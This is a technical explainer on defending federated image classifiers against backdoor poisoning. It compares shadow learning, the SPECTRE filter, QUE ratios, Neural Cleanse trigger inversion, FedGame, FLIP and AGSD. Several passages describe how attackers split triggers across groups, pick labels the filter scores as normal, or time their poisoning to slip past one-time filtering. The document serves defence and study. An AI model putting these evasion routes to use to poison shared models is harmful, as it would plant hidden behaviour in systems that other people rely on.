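M = (1/n) · Σ z_j z_jᵀ

If every client were honest, M would be close to the identity matrix I, which has a variance of 1 in every direction. Directions in which the variance exceeds 1 are suspicious. The server turns this excess into a matrix of weights Q and uses it to score each client:

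Q = exp( β · (M − I) / (‖M‖ − 1) )

QUE score of client j = z_jᵀ Q z_j / Tr(Q)

Here ‖M‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the weights. A direction with variance λ gets the weight exp(β(λ − 1)/(‖M‖ − 1)), which is 1 for a direction with normal variance (λ = 1) and e^β for the most suspicious direction (λ = ‖M‖). The score is a weighted average of the client's squared distances from the mean along each direction.

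The parameter β controls how strongly the score is weighted towards suspicious directions. At β = 0 all directions count equally, and as β goes to infinity only the top one counts. Hayase and colleagues set β to 4, which gives the top direction a weight of about 55. With 32 directions, 31 of them normal, a malicious client that lies 5 units out along the top direction and 1 unit out along each of the others has a QUE score of 16.3. An honest client that lies 1 unit out in every direction scores 1. At β = 0, the malicious client would score only 1.75.

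The next table shows how many poisoned images SPECTRE missed in three attacks on CIFAR-10. In the two- and three-pixel attacks, the attacker splits the poisoned images into groups and marks each group with a different pixel, which spreads the evidence over several directions. Once the model is deployed, the attacker uses all the pixels together.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Missed, β = 0 | Missed, β = 4 | Missed, β = ∞ |
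|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) developed the score for outlier detection in general, in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. The score is named after quantum entropy, a term in the optimisation problem that the weight matrix Q/Tr(Q) solves, and computing it doesn't involve a quantum computer.

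#### The threshold

The server ranks the clients by QUE score and sets a threshold T at the score in position

1.5 × assumed α × n

counting from the highest. It sets aside the clients down to that position and trains on the rest. With 50 clients and an assumed α of 0.3, the position is 22.5, so the server sets aside about 22 clients and keeps 28. If the assumption is right, 15 of the 50 are malicious, and a perfect filter would remove all 15 along with seven honest clients. The factor of 1.5, which comes from the older filter, allows for some honest clients with higher scores than some attackers.

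In centralised training this margin removes little of the data. For the 125 altered trucks, it meant removing 188 of 5,125 images. In the federated example the server excludes nearly half of its clients, and with an α of 0.45 it would exclude about two thirds. There is also less room for mistakes, because a single attacker among the 28 remaining clients makes up 3.6% of them, slightly more than the 3% at which early stopping worked on its own in the EMNIST test.

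The server has to guess α, the fraction of clients that are malicious, and in the experiments of Wang and colleagues the guess was always exactly right. If the server assumed 0.1 when the true value was 0.3, it would set aside seven or eight clients out of 50. At least seven of the 15 attackers would then remain, however good the scores were. Guessing too high is safer but discards more honest clients.

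The server computes U, μ, C and T only once per training cycle, in the round when the backbone converges, and reuses them afterwards. The number of clients above the threshold can therefore vary in later rounds. Computing these values only once also makes the filter vulnerable to an attacker who can predict the convergence round and send more malicious clients to it.

#### Where the filter fails

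SPECTRE's success depends on which classes the attacker picks. Hayase and colleagues repeated the three-pixel attack, with 125 poisoned images, for other pairs of labels. When the attacker labelled trucks as deer, the filter removed 122 of the poisoned images. When the attacker labelled dogs as cats, it removed one, and the ASR after retraining was 66.8%. When the attacker labelled deer as automobiles, it removed none, and the ASR was 34.6%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges poisoned and clean images in an earlier layer, so their representations already look alike in the layer the filter uses.

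These failures also matter when a defender is searching for the target label, because the search relies on the same scores. It may miss a target label whose poisoned examples the filter scores as normal. Wang and colleagues tested only one pair of labels for each dataset, which can't reveal this problem.

### Results when the target label is known

In the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, 50 clients took part in each of 1,200 rounds. Every client had about 100 images, and the data was similar across clients. The trigger was a black 5-by-5-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and each malicious client had ten triggered images. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s in EMNIST and horses as automobiles in CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

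| Defence | EMNIST, α = 0.15 | EMNIST, α = 0.45 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 92.12% | 92.07% |
| Clipping and noise | 100% | 100% | 91.42% | 93.38% |
| RFA | 100% | 100% | 93.53% | 95.98% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 100% | 92.54% | 93.01% |
| FoolsGold | 99.72% | 100% | 89.69% | 91.43% |
| FLAME | 100% | 100% | 93.28% | 93.31% |
| CRFL | 98.73% | 98.84% | 88.44% | 88.91% |
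| SPECTRE on gradients | 99.48% | 100% | 87.54% | 91.93% |
| SPECTRE on representations | 98.99% | 100% | 75.75% | 90.91% |
| Shadow learning | 0.67% | 5.02% | 1.40% | 18.65% |

RFA replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. CRFL clips the updates, adds noise, and combines the predictions of many noisy copies of the final model.

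Shadow learning performs far better than the other defenses in every column. On EMNIST it also kept main task accuracy above 99.5%. Its weakest result is on CIFAR-10 with an α of 0.45, where nearly a fifth of triggered horses were still classified as automobiles. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher figures on CIFAR-10 to the candidate model taking longer to learn the main task, which gives it time to learn more of the backdoor. Results on datasets with more classes fit this explanation. With an α of 0.15 and 0.45, respectively, the ASR was 7.65% and 22.47% on CIFAR-100, and 7.20% and 15.19% on Tiny ImageNet.

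The shape of the trigger made little difference. On EMNIST with an α of 0.45, the ASR was 5.69% for a diagonal line, 5.33% for 25 randomly chosen pixels and 5.85% for a wave pattern across the whole image.

The comparison favours shadow learning because it could stop training its candidate model early, while the other defences had to protect a single model through all 1,200 rounds. The last two rows of the table use the same kind of filter, so the gap between them comes mostly from early stopping and the second model. The results don't show that SPECTRE catches attackers and the other filters don't.

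### What the theory guarantees

Wang and colleagues also prove that the SPECTRE filter works under certain conditions. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the honest clients' vectors for the target label are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, with mean μ_c and covariance C_c. The malicious clients' vectors come from another Gaussian, with mean μ_p, and after whitening they must vary less than the honest ones in every direction. The theorem measures the separation between the two groups in standard deviations of the honest clients:

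ρ = ‖ C_c^(−1/2) · (μ_p − μ_c) ‖

The defender can pick any positive whole number m. If α is small enough, the number of clients in the round is large enough, and

ρ ≥ c_m · √(log(1/α) + ξ)

then with a probability of 9/10 the malicious share of the clients that pass the filter is at most c′_m · α^m. Here ξ is a number below 1 that limits how much the malicious vectors vary, and c_m and c′_m are constants that depend only on m. With m = 3 and an α of 0.1, for example, the malicious share would fall to 0.001 times a constant. A larger m gives a stronger guarantee but requires a larger separation.

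The proof first shows that the direction of greatest variance must point roughly from the honest group to the malicious one, because honest clients vary equally in all directions after robust whitening. The further apart the groups are, the more accurately it points. The proof then shows that most malicious clients lie beyond the threshold along this direction, and that the share that falls short of it shrinks quickly as the separation grows. Wang and colleagues also construct a case under the same assumptions where the filter fails both without whitening and with ordinary whitening, so the robust estimate is essential to the result.

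"Large enough" means on the order of d²/α³ clients, where d is the number of dimensions. The exact requirement also includes an unspecified constant and some logarithmic factors, so any comparison with the experiments is rough. With 32 dimensions and an α of 0.3, d²/α³ is about 38,000 clients in a single round, while the experiments used 50. Even with two dimensions, it would be 148. A smaller α requires more clients, because a few malicious clients add little variance and the filter needs more data to detect it.

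The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments, whose good results are separate, empirical evidence. The proof also takes the limit of infinite β, where only the top direction counts, rather than using a moderate value like 4. The theorem does show why the filter can work and that the separation between the groups matters most.

The theorem requires all honest clients to draw from the same Gaussian distribution. Averages over many similar examples tend towards a Gaussian, but clients are unlikely to share the same one if some photograph signs in snow and others in the desert, or if one client averages over fifty yield signs and another over two.

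A second result, on early stopping, is a corollary of earlier work on training with wrong labels. For a two-layer network and data that fall into well-separated clusters, an early-stopped model classifies triggered inputs correctly with high probability if the poisoned share of the data is at most 1/(4(L − 1)), where L is the number of classes. This limit is about 2.8% with ten classes and 0.25% with a hundred. The networks in the experiments were deeper, so these numbers are at most a rough guide, but they suggest that early stopping tolerates less poison when there are more classes.

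Neither result helps the defender choose a label. Theorem 1 assumes that the server is already filtering on the target label, where the malicious clients' vectors differ from the honest ones. It does not compare the scores for the target label with those for other labels.

### Extending the method to an unknown label

In centralised training, Hayase and colleagues looked for an unknown target label by running their filter on every class and picking the one with the highest average QUE score after whitening. This identified the right label in every test in which the attack success rate without a defence was above 33%. They had 5,000 clean images per class, whereas a federated server has one vector per client, or 50 in a round.

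Shadow learning collects its evidence over several rounds instead. For an unknown label, the procedure of Wang and colleagues has the following steps:

1. The server trains a single backbone model on all clients, as before.
2. Each client sends one average representation for every label in the candidate set.
3. For each of these labels, the server computes a separate filter and trains a separate candidate model on the clients that pass it.
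4. After R rounds, the server compares the labels and continues training only the candidate models of the most suspicious ones.

On EMNIST, R was 50 and the server kept a fifth of the labels, rounded up. A defender who knew nothing about the target would therefore start with ten candidate models and continue with two. When the system is in use, an input goes to a candidate model only if the backbone predicts a label the server kept, and it goes to that label's model.

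The filters for other labels are less able to single out malicious clients than the filter for the target. Suppose the target is "yield", α is 0.3, and the server is filtering on "stop". A malicious client also trains on ordinary stop signs, so its average "stop" vector looks like the other clients'. The filter still sets aside about 22 of the 50 clients, because the threshold depends only on rank, but the vectors give it no good basis for picking the malicious ones. If it picks at random, about eight of the 15 attackers remain among the 28 clients that pass. Their share is then still close to 30%, a level at which early stopping offers little protection.

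The candidate model for "stop" will therefore probably learn the backdoor too. This does little harm as long as the server also keeps the candidate model for "yield". The backbone sends a stop sign with a white square to the "yield" model, which classifies it correctly. The "stop" model would see such a sign only if the backdoor had failed on the backbone. If the server drops the "yield" model, however, the backdoor works just as it would if "yield" had never been a candidate.

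The server decides which labels to keep using the QUE ratio, which can distinguish the target label by measuring how far the suspected clients' QUE scores lie above the rest. The scores come from the backbone's representations, so the server could make this choice without training any candidate model. The number of clients that each filter sets aside does not help identify the target label, because in the first round it is the same for every label.

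## Comparing the labels and choosing the suspects

The server now has a QUE score for every client under each candidate label. The score measures how far the client's average representation lies from the rest. To compare labels, the server reduces each label's scores to a single number, the QUE ratio.

### The QUE ratio

The filter for label y splits the clients at its threshold T. In round r, let Q₁ be the mean score of the clients above T, which the filter suspects, and Q₂ the mean score of those below it. The QUE ratio is

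γ_y(r) = Q₁ / Q₂

If the suspected clients average 9 and the others 1.5, the ratio is 6. The server computes the ratio in each of the first R rounds of candidate-model training and takes the average:

γ̄_y = (1/R) · Σ γ_y(r)

It then keeps the labels with the highest averages. The operator sets a fraction κ, and the number of labels kept is

⌈κ × size of the candidate set⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

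The target should have the highest ratio because malicious clients' averages look ordinary for every other label. Wang and colleagues say the target's ratio is higher than those of other labels "in most cases".

The target label stands out less if the attacker poisons less data, because the score depends on squared distance. In the earlier example with 32 directions, a malicious client 5 units out along the most suspicious direction had a score of 16.3. If the attacker poisoned half as many of the client's images with that label, the client would be 2.5 units out and its score would be about 4.3.

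Averaging over rounds helps because the server samples different clients each time. If the rounds were independent, the random error in an average over 50 rounds would be about a seventh of the error in one round. However, the server reuses one round's filter, so if that filter's estimates are poor for some label, the label's ratio may be off in all 50 rounds.

### Clean labels also have ratios above 1

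A ratio above 1 isn't evidence of an attack. The filter always puts high scorers in one group and low scorers in the other, so Q₁ is larger than Q₂ even when every client is honest.

The ratio for a clean label can be large. Suppose all clients are honest, their whitened vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, and the server assumes α = 0.3. The filter then sets aside the top 45% of clients. If the score weights 32 directions equally, the expected ratio is about 1.5. If the score counts only one direction, it is about 11, because many clients lie close to the mean along any single direction and so have scores near zero. Shadow learning uses β = 4, which falls between these extremes.

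The weight on a single direction depends on the data, so it can differ between clean labels. If most clients photograph yield signs on dry roads and a few photograph them in snow, the direction that separates the two groups may get most of the weight. The ratio for "yield" would then be high even without an attack.

This makes it hard to set a fixed cut-off, such as treating any ratio above 4 as suspicious. Detectors that use the size of a reconstructed trigger have a similar problem. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) found that the right cut-off for two common measures of trigger size varies between datasets. Shadow learning avoids the problem by ranking the labels instead.

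### An example with ten labels

Suppose the road-sign system has ten labels, all of them candidates, and the real target is "yield". The ratios in this table are invented.

| Label | Average QUE ratio (invented) |
|---|---|
| Yield | 6.2 |
| No entry | 3.4 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 2.9 |
| Stop | 2.6 |
| Speed limit 30 | 2.5 |
| Speed limit 50 | 2.4 |
| Speed limit 80 | 2.3 |
| Roundabout | 2.2 |
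| Keep right | 2.1 |
| No parking | 1.9 |

With κ at 0.2, the server keeps two labels, "yield" and "no entry", and stops training the other eight candidate models. If the backbone assigns an input to one of these two labels, the input goes to that label's candidate model.

The server wrongly suspects "no entry", but this does little harm. If the attacker had poisoned less data and the ratio for "yield" had been 2.7, "yield" would have come third and the server would have dropped it.

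### The experiment with an unknown target

Wang and colleagues tested the search on EMNIST with an α of 0.3, R at 50 and κ at 0.2. They varied the candidate set from two labels to all ten, with 20 runs for each size. The server kept the target in every run with up to nine candidates. The defence performed worse with all ten, where the defender knows nothing about the target. They write that the method "degrades gracefully as the set increases".

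The next table compares some of these results with a server that picks labels at random.

| Candidates | Labels kept | Chance of keeping the target at random | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | always kept |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | always kept |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | always kept |
| 9 | 2 | 22% | always kept |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | worse performance |

The ratio clearly carries information about the target. With nine candidates, the probability of keeping the target in all 20 runs by chance is less than one in a trillion. But 20 runs can't show that the method never fails. If the server missed the target 14% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of keeping it in all 20 runs.

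Beating chance is also a low standard. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses a one-tailed binomial test to check whether a detector tested on only 28 models does better than guessing. Under the same test, eight successes in 20 runs with ten candidates would be significant, since a server choosing at random would do that well only 3.2% of the time. But a server with eight successes would still leave the backdoor active in most runs.

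A gradual decline in average performance can also hide complete failures. When the server drops the target label, the attack success rate (ASR) is close to 100%. One such run in 20 would raise the average ASR by only about five percentage points, but the operator of that run would have no protection.

The experiment covers one dataset with ten classes and one attack, in which 7s become 1s. The SPECTRE filter works much better for some pairs of labels than for others, so repeating the experiment with each digit as the target would help show whether "1" is an easy case.

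The centralised version of the search also had the advantage of choosing the number of dimensions k separately for each label. Hayase and colleagues found that the target's score was clearly higher than the others only "for appropriate values" of k. Shadow learning uses a fixed k, so it may compare labels at a value where the target doesn't stand out.

### Testing whether there is an attack at all

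The selection rule and the filters always produce suspects, even when no client is malicious. This is tolerable if the server uses the results only to train candidate models. It would be a mistake to treat them as evidence against particular clients or to ban clients because of them.

Detectors for models that have already been trained usually address the more basic question of whether there is an attack. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), who present one such detector in *MM-BD*, say the fundamental assumption of the problem is that the defender doesn't know this. A federated server could likewise test each label's ratio and report no attack if none is abnormally high.

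Testing each label separately causes many false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a clean label, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among L clean labels is

1 − 0.95^L

If the server tests each label with a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for ten labels and 99.4% for a hundred. These figures are only a guide, because the ratios in shadow learning come from the same clients and the same backbone and so aren't fully independent. To keep the overall rate to at most 5% whether or not the tests are independent, the server can divide 5% by the number of labels, which gives each test a false-alarm rate of 0.5% with ten labels and 0.05% with a hundred.

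*L-RED* (2020), a detector for trained image classifiers, uses a single test on the highest score. It fits a Gamma distribution to the scores of all the other labels, as a model of what clean labels look like. If G(r) is the probability that a clean label scores at most r, and there are K labels, the p-value for the highest score r_max is

p = 1 − G(r_max)^K

The detector reports an attack if p is below a chosen threshold, and names the highest-scoring label as the target. Suppose a clean label would reach the observed score only 0.2% of the time. With ten labels p is 2.0%, which would count as an attack at the 5% level, but with a hundred labels p rises to 18.1% and the same score would not. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar correction by computing one p-value per label and then testing whether the smallest is surprisingly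 small for that number of labels.

A server could apply this test to QUE ratios, but with ten labels it would have to judge a very rare event from a distribution fitted to nine numbers. The fit would also be unreliable if some of the nine were unusual. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) warns that the fit can be biased when several abnormal scores come from the same attack and the detector leaves out only the largest.

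A stricter test also misses more weak attacks. The test would be useful for deciding whether to investigate, but switching off the candidate models whenever it found nothing would be risky.

### A missed target costs more than a wrong suspect

If the defense drops the target label from its suspects, the attack success rate (ASR) stays near 100%. When the target was known, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR on EMNIST of 1.01% at α = 0.25 and 3.12% at α = 0.35.

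The error may also last, because the server chooses the labels only once in the published algorithm. An attacker who behaved honestly until that choice could then start poisoning a label the server had already dropped. An operator could guard against this by repeating the comparison periodically, but clients would then have to keep sending averages for every label.

Each label the server wrongly keeps lowers accuracy slightly and adds the computation for one more candidate model. The accuracy losses add up. If the server keeps all ten labels, and 3% of each candidate model's inputs are ones it gets wrong but the backbone got right, main task accuracy falls by three percentage points.

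Keeping many labels as suspects does more harm when the data change. Wang and colleagues cut the images of the digits 2 to 5 from ten per client to one, with an α of 0.15 and "1" as the known target. Shadow learning still had a main task accuracy of 99.72% and an ASR of 1.03%, because the backbone had learned those digits earlier. A version that used only the candidate model's predictions had a worse trade-off between accuracy and ASR, because that model started from random weights and had few examples. A server that keeps every label has the same weakness, because a newly trained candidate model makes every final prediction.

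### Choosing κ

With ten labels and stable data, there is a good case for setting κ to 1 and keeping them all. The server then can't drop the target label, and the drawbacks are moderate. A smaller κ makes more sense when there are many labels or the data change often.

The right κ depends on how often a clean label outscores the target. Call this probability q, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for every clean label and that they are independent. With ten labels and a q of 5%, the server would miss the target with the following probabilities:

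| κ | Labels kept | Chance of missing the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 37.0% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7.1% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.8% |

A second or third label therefore adds a lot of protection, and each requires one more model. The server can't measure q during a real attack because the target is unknown. The operator could estimate q beforehand by simulating attacks on each label with public data, though the results may differ on real clients' data.

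On average, q × (L − 1) clean labels outscore the target. With q at 5%, this is about 0.5 labels out of 10, 5 out of 100, and 2,500 out of the 50,000 words in a next-word predictor. Always keeping two labels would therefore become less reliable as the number of labels grew, which is a reason to keep a fixed proportion instead. But with κ at 0.2, the next-word predictor would need 10,000 candidate models.

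Rounding also affects the risk of missing the target. With κ at 0.2, the server keeps only one label out of five, so it keeps the target only if the target ranks first. Under the same assumptions, the server would miss the target 18.5% of the time with five candidates, compared with 7.1% with ten. The EMNIST results showed the opposite, with no misses at five candidates and worse performance at ten. Some digits may be much more likely than others to outscore the target, or 20 runs may be too few to show the pattern.

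### How rare classes distort the ranking

A client's average for a class is noisier when the client has fewer examples of it. If one honest client averages over two yield signs and another over 50, the first client's average has five times the standard deviation, and its squared distance from the mean is typically 25 times as large. A class that is rare for some clients but common for others can therefore have a high QUE ratio without an attack, and it may push the target label out of the top few.

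The target label can also be harder to detect when honest clients have few examples of it. If every honest client has one yield sign instead of ten, the standard deviation of their averages is about 3.2 times as large. Whitening divides by this larger spread, so the same shift by an attacker produces a squared distance a tenth as large.

The attackers may also make up a larger share of the clients that hold a rare label. In one EMNIST test, each client held only four of the ten digits, and each malicious client also had ten triggered images labelled "1". With 50 clients and an α of 0.15, about 17 honest clients and seven or eight malicious ones would hold that label. Nearly a third of these clients would be malicious, twice the share the server assumes. If the server based its threshold on the number of clients holding the label, it would set aside only five or six. That would leave at least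 one or two attackers in the low-scoring group, raising Q₂ and lowering the ratio. Shadow learning still held the ASR to 3.34% in this test when the target was known, but Wang and colleagues did not report a search for the label under these conditions.

An attack on a rare label is difficult to stop even when the server knows the target. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of images of the digits 0 and 1 held by honest clients, while each malicious client kept its ten triggered images labelled "1". When honest clients had five images of each of these digits, triggered images made up 26% of all images labelled "1", and the ASR was 14.71%. When they had one of each, the share was 64% and the ASR was 74.58%. Stopping the candidate model's training earlier reduced the ASR to 4.18% and 33.78%, respectively, but lowered main task accuracy from about 99.4% to 98.34%.

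An operator can reduce the risk of dropping a rare target by always keeping rare labels, whatever their ratios. Since few inputs belong to these classes, the extra candidate models have little effect on overall accuracy. The server could also ignore averages based on only a few examples, but it would have to trust the clients to report how many they have.

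## Reconstructing a trigger for each label

The server can find the target label by comparing clients, as in shadow learning, or by examining the model itself through trigger inversion. For each label, the server uses optimisation to find the smallest change to an image that makes the model output that label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, it is probably the target.

Unlike shadow learning, which needs no images on the server, trigger inversion has to test each candidate trigger on images. A server without suitable clean images can use an unrelated dataset or have its clients run the search.

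### Searching for the smallest trigger

The standard method comes from *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, a different group from the one behind shadow learning. It is meant for a user who has a finished model from someone else and some correctly labelled images to test it on.

Getting a clean road-sign model to classify every sign as "yield" requires changing a large part of each image, but a small white square is enough if the model has a backdoor that links the square to "yield". The smallest change that works for the target label is therefore no larger than the attacker's trigger, which the attacker has a reason to keep small.

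A reconstructed trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Applying the trigger to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

for each pixel and colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it completely. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.4, the pattern's is 1 and the mask is 0.5, the new brightness is 0.7. A real sticker would correspond to a mask of only 0s and 1s, but intermediate values let the optimiser adjust the mask gradually.

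For a suspected label y, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average of ℓ(y, f(x′)) over the clean images + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and the loss ℓ is small when the model confidently assigns the label y. The size of the trigger, |m|, is the sum of all mask values. Without this penalty, the optimiser could cover every image with a picture of a yield sign, which would work on any model. If λ is too large, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images.

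The defender repeats the search for every label, so a model with ten labels produces ten triggers.

### Finding an unusually small trigger

The defender then checks whether any of the triggers is much smaller than the others. The sizes in this example are invented.

| Label | Trigger size in pixels (invented) | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 15 | 50 |
| Stop | 52 | 13 |
| No entry | 58 | 7 |
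| Pedestrian crossing | 61 | 4 |
| Speed limit 30 | 64 | 1 |
| Roundabout | 66 | 1 |
| Keep right | 69 | 4 |
| Speed limit 50 | 73 | 8 |
| Speed limit 80 | 78 | 13 |
| No parking | 90 | 25 |

The median size is 65. The median of the distances in the last column, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 7.5. Each label gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD)

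The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Here the denominator is 11.1, so "yield" has an index of 4.5. Neural Cleanse flags any label with an index above 2 and an unusually small trigger. "No parking" has an index of 2.2, but its trigger is unusually large, so Neural Cleanse does not flag it.

Medians work better here than a mean and standard deviation, because the small trigger for "yield" would inflate the standard deviation and reduce the label's index to about 2.5.

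Unlike shadow learning's selection rule, this test does not have to flag a label. If it flags none, the defender concludes that there is no backdoor. The test assumes that most labels are clean, since the median would otherwise reflect the attacked labels.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models with between 10 and 2,622 labels. The anomaly index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in the clean versions. The test flagged only the real target in four of the models. In the other two, both face-recognition models, it also flagged clean labels, 23 in the model with 1,283 labels and one in the other.

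If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall below the cut-off by chance, or 29 out of 1,283. In the clean version of that face-recognition model, none did. The cut-off of 2 therefore doesn't give a predictable false-alarm rate.

### The label is easier to find than the trigger

The reconstructed trigger may look quite different from the real one. The next table compares their sizes in the same six models.

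| Model | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the real one. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere and was less than a sixth of the real trigger's size. The attackers had designed those two triggers to activate particular neurons strongly, and many other patterns activated the same neurons. All six reconstructed triggers still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 97.5%.

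A defender who only wants to identify the target label doesn't need an exact copy of the trigger. An exact copy matters more for defences that train the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger.

### Running the search on the server

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, have the server run trigger inversion in every round and use the result to decide how much each client counts. A round goes like this:

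1. The server averages all the updates without filtering. If there are attackers, the resulting model is probably backdoored.
2. It searches this averaged model for a trigger and a target label. The experiments mostly used Neural Cleanse.
3. It adds the reconstructed trigger to its own clean images and runs them through each client's model.
4. It gives each client a "genuine score", which is 1 minus the share of these images that the client's model assigns to the suspected label.
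5. It discards the unfiltered average and computes a new one, weighting each client's update by its score.

If client i has the score p_i and sends the update g_i, the new model is

w_new = w + η · Σ p_i g_i / Σ p_i

where η is the server's learning rate. Suppose the server has 200 clean images, 20 of them real yield signs. A malicious client's model classifies 190 of the images with the reconstructed trigger as "yield", so its score is 0.05. An honest client's model does so only for the 20 real yield signs and scores 0.9, which gives it 18 times the weight. In the experiments, the malicious clients' scores fell to almost zero within a few rounds.

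Jia and colleagues used ten clients, six of them malicious, and trained for 200 rounds. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 against the scaling attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. FLTrust, another defence that requires clean data on the server, weights clients by how closely their updates resemble one that the server computes from its own images.

| Defence | ASR, similar clients | ASR, uneven clients | Main task accuracy, uneven clients |
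|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.80% | 99.92% | 75.35% |
| Krum | 99.94% | 99.92% | 67.66% |
| DeepSight | 98.58% | 99.03% | 77.76% |
| FLTrust | 99.46% | 99.82% | 75.08% |
| FedGame, CIFAR-10 images | 8.92% | 11.76% | 73.88% |
| FedGame, traffic-sign images | 9.24% | 12.03% | 73.57% |

An ASR of about 10% is about as low as this measure goes. Without an attack, the ASR was 8.39% for similar clients and 9.67% for uneven ones, presumably because about a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. Main task accuracy with uneven clients was 80.25% without an attack, so the protected model was still more than six percentage points less accurate.

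The method in the last row is especially useful for a server that has no data from the clients' domain. It used 5,000 photographs of traffic signs to protect a model that classifies animals and vehicles. This can work because the server only checks whether the trigger pushes images towards one label, so it doesn't need to know what the images show.

FedGame also works when most clients are malicious. With 80% malicious clients on the MNIST digits, its attack success rate was 9.84%, compared with 99.95% for FLTrust. More attackers strengthen the backdoor in the averaged model, which should make the trigger easier to find.

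The backdoor may be harder to detect when α is small. Jia and colleagues varied α between 20% and 80%, whereas the leakage experiments on shadow learning used 3%. One attacker among 50 clients may barely affect a single round's average, so the search could miss the backdoor until it has built up over many rounds. By then, honest clients would be starting from a backdoored model, and their models might respond to the trigger too, in which case the scores would no longer separate honest clients from malicious ones.

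Jia and colleagues report the ASR, but not how often the search identified the target label. When they shortened the optimisation from 100 steps to 20, the ASR was still only 13.23%. This suggests that a rough reconstruction is enough for weighting clients, but it doesn't show that it identifies the label reliably.

FedGame also proves a limit on how far the model can drift from one trained without an attack. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one with a single bowl-shaped minimum. Neural networks don't have such a loss, so the evidence for FedGame comes from the experiments.

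The search needs only the averaged model, so a server that uses secure aggregation could still look for the target label this way, but it couldn't score individual clients.

### Running the search on the clients

Clients have the clean data that many servers lack. FederatedReverse (2021) was an early attempt to adapt trigger inversion to federated learning. Zhang, Tao and colleagues, in *FLIP* (2022), give the whole job to honest clients:

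1. Each honest client receives the shared model, which may be backdoored, and uses its own images to reconstruct triggers from it.
2. It adds these triggers to its images but keeps the correct labels.
3. It trains on these images along with its ordinary ones and sends back its update.

In the road-sign example, an honest client would add a reconstructed white square to its stop signs and label them "stop". This counteracts the malicious clients' false labels. Once deployed, the system also rejects low-confidence predictions.

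The next table shows the results when the attackers took part in every round.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, FLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00% | 1.93% | 98.71% | 96.62% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.99% | 17.65% | 80.35% | 72.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.73% | 22.90% | 77.83% | 71.28% |

FLIP helps a great deal, but on CIFAR-10 the model still misclassified more than a fifth of triggered images. On MNIST, Krum had a better ASR (0.14%) and accuracy (97.59%) than FLIP, an exception to Zhang and colleagues' claim that existing defences all failed in this setting. Krum also had a lower ASR than FLIP on CIFAR-10, at 18.79%, but its accuracy was only 40.29%.

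When each attacker took part in only one round, FLIP's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 7.83%. Several simpler defences did better, including FoolsGold with 3.70%.

Clients hold different data, which limits the training each can do. A client needs images of both "stop" and "yield" signs to train the model to separate them in both directions. A client with only stop signs can train in only one direction, and Zhang and colleagues adapted the procedure to allow this.

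They also prove that the defence reduces the backdoor's effect if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. The proof covers a simple linear classifier with one honest and one malicious client. The face-recognition results from Neural Cleanse show that a reconstruction can activate a backdoor without resembling the attacker's trigger, so the reconstruction won't always be close enough for the proof to apply.

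In FLIP, the clients repair the model themselves. The server isn't given the target label, but the repair doesn't depend on the server choosing the right one. FLIP also needs no access to individual updates, which should make it compatible with secure aggregation.

### Where a model's mistakes gather

A server can look for signs of a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial perturbations, small calculated changes to an image that cause a model to misclassify it. A backdoored model tends to misclassify these images as the target label, and with higher confidence than a clean model, whose mistakes are spread over many labels.

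The AGSD defence averages all updates into a provisional model and divides the clients into two groups with similar updates. The server then uses the provisional model to calculate perturbations for about 50 clean images, and runs the altered images through each client's model. It gives more trust to clients whose models give varied, low-confidence answers. It keeps the group with the higher average trust, except for clients with a poor record from earlier rounds.

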